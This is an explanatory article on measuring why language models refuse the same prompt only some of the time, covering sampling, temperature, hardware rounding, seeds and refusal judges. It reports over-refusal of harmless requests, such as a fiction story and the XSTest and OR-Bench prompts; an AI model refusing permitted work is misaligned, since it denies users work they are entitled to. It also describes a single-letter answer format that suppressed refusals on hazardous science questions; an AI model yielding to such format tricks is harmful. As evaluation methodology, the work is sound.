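# Separating sampling noise from systematic triggers in language model refusals

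## Why the same prompt is sometimes refused and sometimes answered

A language model refuses a prompt when its response declines to carry out the request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but models also refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. The same model also often refuses a prompt on one occasion and answers it, word for word the same, on another. Sometimes the difference comes from the prompt or its context, and sometimes it comes only from chance, because language models draw words at random when they produce text.

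Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short story in which visiting aliens produce lost documents that cast doubt on a religion's account of its past. They send the same request in ten new conversations, and the chatbot refuses three times. The count alone is not enough to conclude either that the model has a rule against fiction about religion or that the refusals were a glitch.

Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) describes a real case like this example. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, refused to help the writer with such a story, even after the writer repeatedly explained that it was fiction. The writer then entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, which produced the story without objection.

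### How a model draws a response

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this draw as the unsurprising reason a chatbot answers the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

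The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this to write down the probability that a model refuses a prompt x:

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over a list of refusal texts y

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of y. Suppose that for the alien story the first token is "I" with probability 0.32, and that "'m" and then "sorry" each have probability 0.97 given the tokens before them. The opening "I'm sorry" then has probability 0.32 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.30, so a user will see it in roughly three runs out of ten. The formula's accuracy depends on its list of refusal openings, which in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* consists of stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate".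 It misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts ordinary answers that begin with "No,". The alternative is to sample many responses from the model and count the refusals.

### What a test can settle

A *run* is one response to a prompt, generated with no memory of earlier runs. The *condition* is everything that stays fixed across a set of runs: the prompt's wording, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), any earlier conversation turns, the model version and the settings. The *refusal probability* is the share of runs that would be refusals if someone repeated the prompt endlessly under one condition.

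In the Android Authority author's first conversation, each repeated refusal followed text that already contained the earlier ones. This changed the condition, so by these definitions the refusals were not separate runs of one prompt.

*Sampling noise* is the variation between runs that remains when the condition is fixed. If the refusal probability is 30%, ten runs give exactly three refusals only about 27% of the time. They give none or one about 15% of the time, and five or more about as often. If the refusal probability is unknown and ten runs give three refusals, that result is compatible with a probability anywhere from roughly 11% to 60%, by one common method of calculation.

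A *trigger* is a feature of the condition whose presence changes the refusal probability. It might be a word, a description of the user, an earlier turn or a setting.

Intermittent refusals can be both random and systematic. If a model's probability of refusing a prompt stays at 30% week after week, that probability is a property of the model, like the bias of a bent coin, and it distinguishes the model from one that refuses the same prompt 2% of the time. Each refusal is still a chance event, so studying the prompt will not explain why the fourth run ended in a refusal and the fifth did not. A tester can find out whether the refusal probability differs between two conditions.

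A trigger can raise or lower the probability of refusal without fully determining the outcome. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, ten times each. They then took questions from those the model had refused at least six times, offered four possible answers, and added an instruction to reply with a single letter. The instruction cut the probability that the response would begin with "I", this model's usual start to a refusal, from about 0.5 to about 0.05. A sentence that only described the question as multiple-choice left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The result held across three wordings of the instruction, so it is unlikely to be due to one odd phrase.

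### Four explanations of an intermittent refusal

Three refusals in ten can come about in four ways.

When a model refuses a prompt in three of ten runs and answers it in the other seven, the simplest explanation is that nothing changed between runs. The model has a fixed probability of refusing the prompt, somewhere near 30%, and random sampling produced the different outcomes. If so, searching the three refusals for a shared cause is a waste of time, because they were produced under the same conditions as the seven answers.

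The condition may also have changed without the tester noticing. People who use a chatbot through an app see only part of what the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automated safety checks on two of its models cover memory, connected services, web search results and files as well as the latest message, so content the user never typed can lead to a block. Anthropic also says it is adding signals about how much it trusts an account to these checks. The same sentence typed on two accounts, or on one account a week apart, may therefore be tested under different conditions. The block in such a case comes from a separate classifier rather than from the model's random sampling of words.

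Numerical variation in the serving system can also change a response, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines traced this variation mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one ranks higher. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to the open model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each at temperature 0. Only 17.6% of the prompts got five identical responses.

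Finally, the responses may not differ in any way that matters, and the inconsistency may come from the judge, which is the model, person or text rule that labels each response as a refusal or not. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 of Larsen's prompts, but the judge, another language model, labeled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts.

Several causes can be at work at once, and the number of refusals alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose an app inserts a stored note about the user into 30% of conversations, picked at random, and the model always refuses the story with the note and never refuses it without. Three refusals in ten runs are then exactly as likely as they would be if there were no trigger and every run had a 30% chance of refusal. Counting refusals over a thousand runs would not separate the two cases either. To tell them apart, the tester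 has to record what the model received on each run or hold it fixed. The order of the runs can also help a little. If the operator had rewritten the system prompt halfway through, for example, the refusals would tend to cluster on one side of the change.

### Why the opening words often settle the matter

When the prompt and settings are fixed, much of the randomness in whether a model refuses comes from sampling the first few tokens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set, using greedy decoding. The model refused 91 of them, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". After such an opening, the model is unlikely to go on to give a helpful answer. Howard and colleagues also found that, of 8,512 greedy refusals across seven models, only 31 began as if complying and then declined. For models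 like these, the probability of a refusal is therefore close to the probability of sampling an opening that refuses.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern in sampled text. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the token "I" opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. The 99.5% is partly a result of their method, since they identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The first token is much less predictable for harmless requests. In a test that accompanies *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and studying chat agents, the most likely first token for such requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

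Training seems to explain some of this uniformity. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on an explicit refusal followed by reasons with models trained on the reasons alone. Training on the explicit refusal made the first token more predictable on harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. But the set phrases differ between models, even within one family. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Qwen3-8B apologised or expressed regret in 14% of its refusals and the larger Qwen3-32B in 61%, so a list of refusal openings that works well for one may work poorly for the other.

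Reasoning models complicate the picture. Before the response proper they write a reasoning text, often a long one, and the software draws that text at random too. By the time the first word of the response comes up, hundreds of draws may already have tilted the outcome. (Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that offered it, so their counts say little about this case.)

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the point in the reasoning at which the outcome settles. For each prompt, they sampled eight reasoning texts, cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. They measured disagreement among those eight responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the reasoning,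 average disagreement was already below 0.2. For comparison, a 5% refusal rate would give 0.19.

So the outcome is usually settled early in the reasoning. The measure only compares responses that share a beginning, though, so the outcome could still differ between runs that begin differently. For example, a prompt might have a refusal probability of 30% because three in ten of its reasoning texts lean towards refusal early on and end in one. Still, the prompt itself affects the outcome considerably. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, and it predicted the final outcome with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers) of 76% to 88%, depending on the model.

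### Two costly mistakes

One mistake is to report a trigger when the outcomes differ only by chance. Say the alien story has a refusal probability of 30%. A user gets a refusal, changes "religion" to "tradition", tries again and gets the story. Even if the change of word has no effect, the second attempt succeeds 70% of the time, and the user wrongly concludes that the word mattered. A developer who draws the same conclusion may spend weeks removing a sensitivity that never existed. A writer at Android Authority suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to satisfy the US government. In a later round of about half a dozen chats, spread mainly over three models, only one met real resistance. The suspicion could be correct, but so few chats are hardly evidence for or against it.

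The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real trigger as chance, which is also easy to do with a small test. Suppose a word raises the refusal probability from 10% to 30%, a large effect for anyone who runs a service. If a tester does five runs with the word and five without, the runs with the word will produce no more refusals than the runs without it in about a third of such tests.

A 2026 case at Anthropic shows how systematic changes can look like random variation, though it concerned response quality, not refusals. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that users of its programming tool began to complain in March. The complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company's own tests did not initially reproduce the problem. Three changes were responsible: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept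 discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt line that limited the length of responses. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The last fix came on April 20, nearly seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that early complaints about three infrastructure bugs that year were also hard to separate from the usual variation.

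## How temperature and serving hardware change whether a model refuses

The probability that a model refuses a prompt depends on the temperature, sometimes heavily. Two testers can send the same prompt to the same model, report refusal rates of 0% and 27%, and both be right, because one used greedy decoding and the other a temperature of 2. The hardware and software that run the model usually have a smaller effect on refusals, but they help explain why a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next even at temperature 0.

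### How temperature changes the odds

A language model first gives every token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over every token j in the vocabulary

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Dividing by T shrinks the differences between logits when T is above 1 and stretches them when T is below 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, notes that software offering a temperature of 0 usually treats it as a special case and switches to greedy decoding or something close to it.

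Suppose a response can begin in only two ways, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer, and the refusing opening's logit is 2 lower. At temperature T, the formula then gives the refusing opening a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2/T)). If its logit is 2 higher instead, the two openings' probabilities swap.

| Setting | Refusal probability, refusing opening 2 logits behind | Refusal probability, refusing opening 2 logits ahead |
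|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| T = 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| T = 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Raising the temperature makes refusals more common on the first prompt and less common on the second. In a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the average refusal rate would be 50% at every temperature, even though the rate on each prompt changed.

A real model can open its response in many ways, so greedy decoding can pick an outcome that most users would not see. Suppose that at T = 1 the refusing opening has a probability of 40% and three answering openings have 20% each. Greedy decoding takes the refusing opening every time, while a user at T = 1 gets an answer in 60% of runs. The refusal probability is 57% at T = 0.5 and 32% at T = 2.

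Software often combines temperature with a rule that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the two-option example where the refusing opening is less likely, a top-p of 0.8, the default for Qwen2.5-7B, removes that opening at T = 1 because the answering opening already has a probability of 88.1%. When the temperature passes about 1.44, the answering opening drops below 80%, so the refusing opening is no longer discarded and the refusal probability jumps from 0 to 20%.

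### How many greedy refusals survive sampling

Howard and colleagues measured how temperature affects refusals in order to evaluate a decoding method designed to preserve a model's greedy refusals at high temperatures. They gave 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, to seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model responded to each prompt once with greedy decoding, then ten times at each of three temperatures. Three judge models labeled the responses by majority vote. Each model refused between 1,107 and 1,313 of the prompts under greedy decoding, and the table shows how it responded to those same prompts with ordinary sampling.

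| Temperature | Greedy refusals that remained refusals in a sampled run (average) | Greedily refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten runs (range across models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 3.2% to 17.2% |
| 1.5 | 95.1% | 5.9% to 25.8% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 14.5% to 38.2% |

(The averages give equal weight to each model on each of three test sets.)

At T = 1, Qwen2.5-7B did not refuse in about 5.5% of sampled runs on prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. These non-refusals clustered on a minority of prompts. If every prompt had the same 5.5% chance of a non-refusal, about 43% of the prompts would have shown at least one in ten runs. Only 17% did, and on those prompts the model did not refuse in roughly a third of the runs. It refused the remaining prompts in all ten runs, so greedy decoding missed variation only on the 17%.

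Sampling can also add refusals, as expected from the two-option example. XSTest, one of the three test sets, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Qwen3.8-27B answered 94.4% of these under greedy decoding and 82.8% at T = 2. Part of this 11.6-point fall is incoherent text, which Howard and colleagues counted as a failure to answer, but such text never exceeded 7.2% of responses anywhere in the study, so it can't explain the whole fall. Gemma-4-E4B instead answered more of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, rising from 71% to 76.6%.

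A tester who detects refusals by searching for stock phrases would greatly overestimate the effect of temperature. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, refusals with a stock opening fell from 72.5% of sampled responses at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, since the model mostly kept refusing but in less standard words.

Temperature alone does not fully describe a test condition, because the figures for high temperatures also depend on the rule for discarding unlikely tokens. With its default rule, Llama-3.1-8B produced incoherent text in 70.5% of pilot responses at T = 1.5 and in nearly all of them at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues used a different rule for that model.

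### Why greedy decoding does not make runs identical

Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, but its output can still vary with server load, because load changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order affects rounding.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, BF16 can represent numbers only in steps of about 0.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1 gives about 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. Producing a single token takes a vast number of additions like these.

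LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the serving software SGLang, explains that the order in which numbers are added depends on how the software splits long sums into blocks. That split depends on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), disputes the common explanation that results vary because parallel processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. It says that generating text rarely uses the kind of addition for which that order would matter, and warns that the batch effect occurs on CPUs as well as GPUs.

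Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close two tokens' logits must be for rounding to swap their order. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and compared the most probable next token at 32,640 positions. The token changed at 62 positions, and at each of these the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed, so the rounding is repeatable for a given batch shape and the variation comes from changes in the shape.

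In a separate comparison of number formats on the same small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that fewer tokens changed at higher precision: 320 in BF16, 45 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

They also found that a quick check for the problem can mislead. In BF16, with texts of 384 tokens, a batch of eight changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of all positions. With texts of 512 tokens, batching did not change the gap at any position. A tester who checked only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the set-up was deterministic.

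A changed token becomes part of the context for every later token, so long responses are the most affected. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy on competition mathematics problems across the twelve set-ups was 9.2 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The two non-reasoning models varied by less than 2 points on the same problems in BF16.

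Factors other than batching can also change the arithmetic. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched between two implementations of attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. This changed the greedy text on 39% to 55% of mathematics problems, depending on the model, while repeating a run with the same implementation changed it on less than 1%. Prefix caching, which reuses stored computations when prompts share a beginning, changed the text on 30% to 52% of problems.

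### How often rounding changes a refusal

The wording of a model's response can change between runs without changing whether the model refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with lookalike letters. When they repeated greedy runs of the same model under the same condition, only 12% to 58% of the responses were byte-for-byte identical, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels changed.

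Changes from refusal to compliance and from compliance to refusal nearly cancelled out. In nine conditions that Zhang and colleagues repeated, the refusal rate on harmful prompts changed by at most 2 percentage points. A single greedy pass over 100 prompts can therefore give a fairly stable refusal rate and still misclassify a few individual prompts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to batch composition. Some of the changed labels may instead come from their judge, a commercial model accessed over the internet, because its verdicts could also vary.

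Why are refusals so much more stable than the text? Most near-ties probably come after the opening words have settled the matter, so that a changed token alters only the wording. For rounding to change the opening itself, the refusing and answering openings must be almost tied. In the two-option example, a gap of less than 0.05 logits means a refusal probability between 48.7% and 51.3% at T = 1. So when server load flips a greedy outcome at the first token, the prompt is likely to be one that would split almost evenly under sampling. (Reasoning models are a different matter, since a changed token early in the reasoning may lead to a different conclusion.)

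The same rounding hardly affects a refusal rate from sampled runs. Shifting the gap from 2 logits to 1.95 raises the refusal probability at T = 1 from 11.9% to 12.5%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of runs per condition to detect reliably. Under greedy decoding, a shift of the same size that crosses a tie changes the refusal rate from 0% to 100%.

Replacing the serving engine can have a larger effect. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, changed by 8.9 percentage points when only the engine changed. Part of the variation between engines came from numerical differences, and the rest came from different default settings, which a tester can correct.

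Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can remove most of the rounding variation. SGLang offers operations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and 32-bit arithmetic makes changed tokens far rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that either option roughly doubles the computing resources needed. This is worthwhile for reproducing a particular response exactly, but seldom for estimating a refusal probability.

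### What a seed controls

Software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. Hydari and Iqbal describe each draw as a lookup. The token probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the next number in the sequence selects the token whose interval contains it. If the refusing opening occupies the first 11.9% of the range, a draw of 0.05 produces a refusal and a draw of 0.60 produces an answer. Reusing the seed repeats the draw, which selects the same token if the probabilities are also the same.

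A fixed seed helps a tester examine one response in detail, but it can't show how often a model refuses. Apart from rounding differences, ten runs with the same seed produce the same response, so they show either ten refusals or none. A tester who sets seeds should use a different one for each run and record them, as Howard and colleagues did with their ten seeds per temperature.

A seed fixes only the random draws. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a seed in a managed service usually cannot control batch composition, numerical precision, request routing or the model version. If one of these shifts the token probabilities slightly and a draw falls near the boundary between two tokens' probability intervals, the sampled token can change even with the same seed.

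Using the same seed does not make two different prompts directly comparable. The prompts produce different token probabilities, so the same random draw can select different tokens. Once the tokens differ, the remaining draws are used to continue two different texts.

### Lowering the temperature for steadier results

Lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs, but it also changes the refusal probability being measured. Suppose a service runs at T = 1 and receives the prompt whose refusing opening is 2 logits behind. Out of 10,000 requests, the service will refuse about 1,190. A test at T = 0.5 would predict about 180 refusals, and a greedy test would predict none. More runs at T = 0.5 would not correct this error, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the refusal rate at T = 0.5.

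Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. Doing so may not reduce the variance of an average over many prompts.

In a hypothetical example, a tester picks 100 prompts at random from a large collection in which half have a refusal probability of 11.9% at T = 1 and half have 88.1%, so the true average is 50%. With one run per prompt, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is 5 percentage points both at T = 1 and under greedy decoding. The greedy error comes entirely from which prompts the tester picked, so repeating the runs cannot reduce it. At T = 1, part of the error comes from the random draws, and ten runs per prompt reduce the total to 3.9 points. The greedy reruns would agree almost perfectly, so their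 result would look more reliable than the ten-run average at T = 1 even though it is less accurate.

### Choosing and recording the settings

A test meant to support a claim about what users experience should use the deployed temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalties, token limit and reasoning setting. An operator can copy these from its own service. An outside tester who sends prompts through a provider's API learns how the model behaves there, but the provider's chatbot may use different settings.

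Greedy decoding is still useful as a diagnostic. One greedy run takes little compute and shows how the model responds when it always picks the most probable next token. If a model answers a prompt under greedy decoding but refuses it in 12% of sampled runs, the refusals come from sampling lower-ranked tokens, and a hidden change in conditions isn't needed to explain them. If adding a word to the prompt turns a greedy answer into a greedy refusal, the word may be a trigger. But the original prompt may have been close to a tie between answering and refusing, and then almost any edit could have had the same effect. The tester should follow up with repeated sampled runs at the deployed settings.

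With an open model, a tester can also read the logits for the first token and see whether the most likely opening leads by 0.05 or by 5. A greedy response does not reveal this gap.

For accuracy tests, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling over several runs and reporting error bars when there is enough computing power. For a single greedy run, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic. Both recommendations also make sense for refusal tests.

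If a provider offers no temperature control, a tester cannot study the effect of temperature but can still estimate a refusal probability at the provider's unknown default. The tester should record the exact model name, the dates of the runs and that the provider set the temperature. The provider might change its default during a test, so it is best to alternate between the conditions being compared instead of finishing one before starting the other. Asking the model in the prompt to be consistent does not replace a temperature control, because it changes the prompt.

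The options for setting temperature or a seed can differ between models from the same company, so it helps to check the provider's current documentation for the exact model. To test whether the temperature setting has any effect, one can request the opening of a story twenty times at the lowest permitted temperature and twenty times at the highest. If the wording varies just as much in both sets, the service may be ignoring the setting.

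The record should include the reasoning setting because the reasoning text can change the outcome. For example, Howard and colleagues' survival figures may not hold for the same models with reasoning on. The default setting can also change, as it did in Anthropic's programming tool in 2026.

The token limit also needs to be recorded. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. The reasoning used up the whole limit every time, so the model never reached an answer. In a refusal test, a rule that searches for stock phrases would probably count such runs as non-refusals, and a judge told to look for any failure to help might count them as refusals, but either result would be caused by the token limit.

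## Deciding what counts as a refusal and checking the judge

After fixing the settings, a tester still needs a judge to label each response. If the judge mislabels a few ordinary answers as refusals, a model that never refuses a prompt will seem to refuse it now and then, and the tester may search for the cause of refusals that never happened.

### Choosing a labeling rule

Suppose a chatbot is asked for the alien story and outlines the plot but declines to write the lost documents. A yes-or-no rule has to count this as either a refusal or an answer. Larsen's judges could call it partial, because they had three labels: refuse, partial and comply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) added a fourth label for responses that only ask the user a question.

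Partial responses probably matter more than they used to. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe-completions, which help as far as safety limits allow, so the model can give partial help as well as full help or a refusal. OpenAI reports that this made the model both safer and more helpful than refusal-based training did.

How partial responses are counted affects how unstable a model looks. In Larsen's data, the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in 20 runs was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial responses counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. A tester can record three labels and merge them afterwards, but splitting a yes-or-no label means reading every response again. It is best to choose the merging rule before seeing the results, so that the choice can't favor a particular finding.

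The rule also has to cover less obvious cases. Jordan's instructions to the judges count a response as compliance if it contains the requested content, even with warnings attached. An offer to do a different task, such as giving marketing tips to a user who asked for a fake review, is a refusal. If a user asks for information, correctly explaining that the question rests on a false premise is compliance, but declining to write a requested text for the same reason is a refusal. Jordan treats a response that hits the token limit with fewer than 400 characters of visible text as a failed call and leaves it out of the data.

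### Text matching and model judges

A text rule that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" takes little compute and always gives the same text the same label, but it can miss refusals because models word them differently. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, once each. Two judge models, neither from the tested model's developer, labeled the responses, and a response counted as a refusal only if both judges called it one. Jordan also applied a text rule that looks for refusal phrases at the start of the response.

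| Model | Refusals by text match | Refusals by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 7.0% | 11.5% |

GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, so the text rule overcounts its refusals. Opus 5 declines in a more conversational way, and the text rule misses many of its refusals. GPT-5 mini refuses 4.7 times as often as Opus 5 according to the text rule, but 1.8 times as often according to the judges' labels.

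Text matching is also risky when comparing two conditions on one model, because changing the condition can change the model's wording. A higher temperature did this in Howard and colleagues' tests, and a system prompt instruction to use a friendlier tone could too.

Model judges can also be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues used a yes-or-no judge to flag successful jailbreaks, but it flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to harmless prompts that contained no attack, so they did not report attack success rates. A tester can check a refusal judge in a similar way by giving it responses that clearly answer or clearly refuse, since a judge that mislabels these can't be relied on for harder cases.

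### Three layers that can produce a refusal

A request can fail at three points. The provider may run an input classifier, a separate program that blocks the request before or during generation. The model itself may write a refusal. An output filter may withhold a response after the model has written it.

Jordan distinguished these layers using the status information that providers return with each response. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2% in writing. The classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of these refusals, which a combined refusal rate of 23.6% would not show.

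Over the whole screen, the classifier blocked 794 prompts for Opus 5, and the model refused 790 in writing. Its refusal rate is therefore 10.3% if only written refusals count, 11.5% if the blocked prompts are also left out of the total, and 20.7% if blocks count as refusals. GPT-5 mini had no blocks, so its rate is 20.9% by all three measures. Opus 5 therefore refuses about as often as GPT-5 mini if blocks count as refusals, and about half as often if they don't.

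Finding triggers also requires counting blocked runs and written refusals separately. Suppose adding a word to a prompt raises the share of blocked runs from 2% to 10% and lowers the share of written refusals from 10% to 2%. The total stays at 12%, so a tester who looks only at the total will miss both changes. The layers also respond to different things. For example, temperature can't affect a classifier that blocks a request before the model generates any tokens.

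A judge that reads only the response text can't count blocks reliably. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a request that Anthropic's classifiers decline comes back as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and often no text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes blocks that come partway through a response, and a judge might label the unfinished text as compliance. Google's services report blocks in more than one way. *Safety and content filters* describes a field that gives the reason for blocking a prompt, while *Safety settings* describes an HTTP 400 error for a blocked input or response. Test software that discards failed calls would drop the refusals returned as errors from the data.

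Some provider features can change the system being tested partway through a test. Anthropic lets developers automatically retry a declined request on another model, and later requests in that conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. A tester should turn this feature off or record which model produced each response. OpenAI may delay responses to a user who appears to be violating its policies while it runs extra checks, and no text appears if a check fails. A long series of borderline test prompts from one account could conceivably set off these checks, making the system stricter for later runs than for earlier ones.

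### Measuring judge noise

A model judge generates its label the same way it generates any other text, so it can label the same response differently each time. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. Verdicts on items near the pass/fail boundary then changed between identical runs. On some items, up to about half of 20 runs disagreed with the rest, which is the most disagreement possible with two labels.

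Setting the judge's temperature to 0 made its verdicts more consistent, but 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still varied even when Tamba forced greedy decoding by allowing only the top token. Because these items were borderline, the result does not show how often verdicts vary on ordinary responses. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer offer a temperature setting.

Studies of judges in other tasks found similar patterns. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. The GPT-5 models that *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used to grade programming homework could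 not be run at a temperature below 1. When GPT-5 mini graded the same work five times, 9.7% of its confidence labels changed.

This noise matters less for averages than for individual prompts. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 regraded a set of medical answers on another day. Some individual verdicts changed, but the overall conclusions did not. A tester checking whether one particular prompt is refused intermittently depends on individual verdicts, so such changes can affect the result.

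The cleanest check is to label identical responses more than once, since any change in the label must come from the judge. Larsen found the nine inconsistently labeled Qwen 2.5 prompts this way, which were 5.8% of the 154 prompts with five identical responses. For Llama 3.1, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for only 1 of 643 such prompts (0.2%). The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the noise.

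The same judge was therefore much noisier on one model's responses than on the other's, so a tester should measure judge noise on responses from the model under test. The tester can do this by saving the responses and sending each one to the judge twice, without waiting for the model to repeat itself. This check finds only inconsistent errors, so it will miss any kind of response that the judge mislabels every time.

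### Agreement between two judges

A second judge can reveal some of these consistent errors. Larsen had both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. This sounds high, but most of the responses were refusals, so the judges would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

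Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. The Llama judge labeled 87.0% of the responses as refusals and the Claude judge 80.4%, so both would assign that label by chance 69.9% of the time (0.870 × 0.804). The other two labels bring chance agreement to 71.2%. The observed agreement was 89.1%, so kappa is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

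Larsen's full table of labels is less reassuring than either figure. The two judges agreed on only 46% of the 7,072 responses that at least one of them labeled as something other than a refusal. The Claude judge was also less likely to call a response a refusal. It labeled 2,520 of the Llama judge's refusals as partial or comply, while the reverse happened only 203 times. Switching from one judge to the other would therefore change the measured refusal rate by 6.6 percentage points without any change in the model.

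Kappa can be misleading when nearly all responses get the same label, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements lower it sharply. In Jordan's data, one pair of judges agreed on 86.1% of 36 responses from GPT-5.6 sol with a kappa of 0.21, and on 85.0% of 300 responses from GPT-5 mini with a kappa of 0.63. Reporting the full table of labels along with kappa helps. The labels may still be wrong when kappa is high, since two judges can make the same mistake.

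### How judge errors distort a refusal rate

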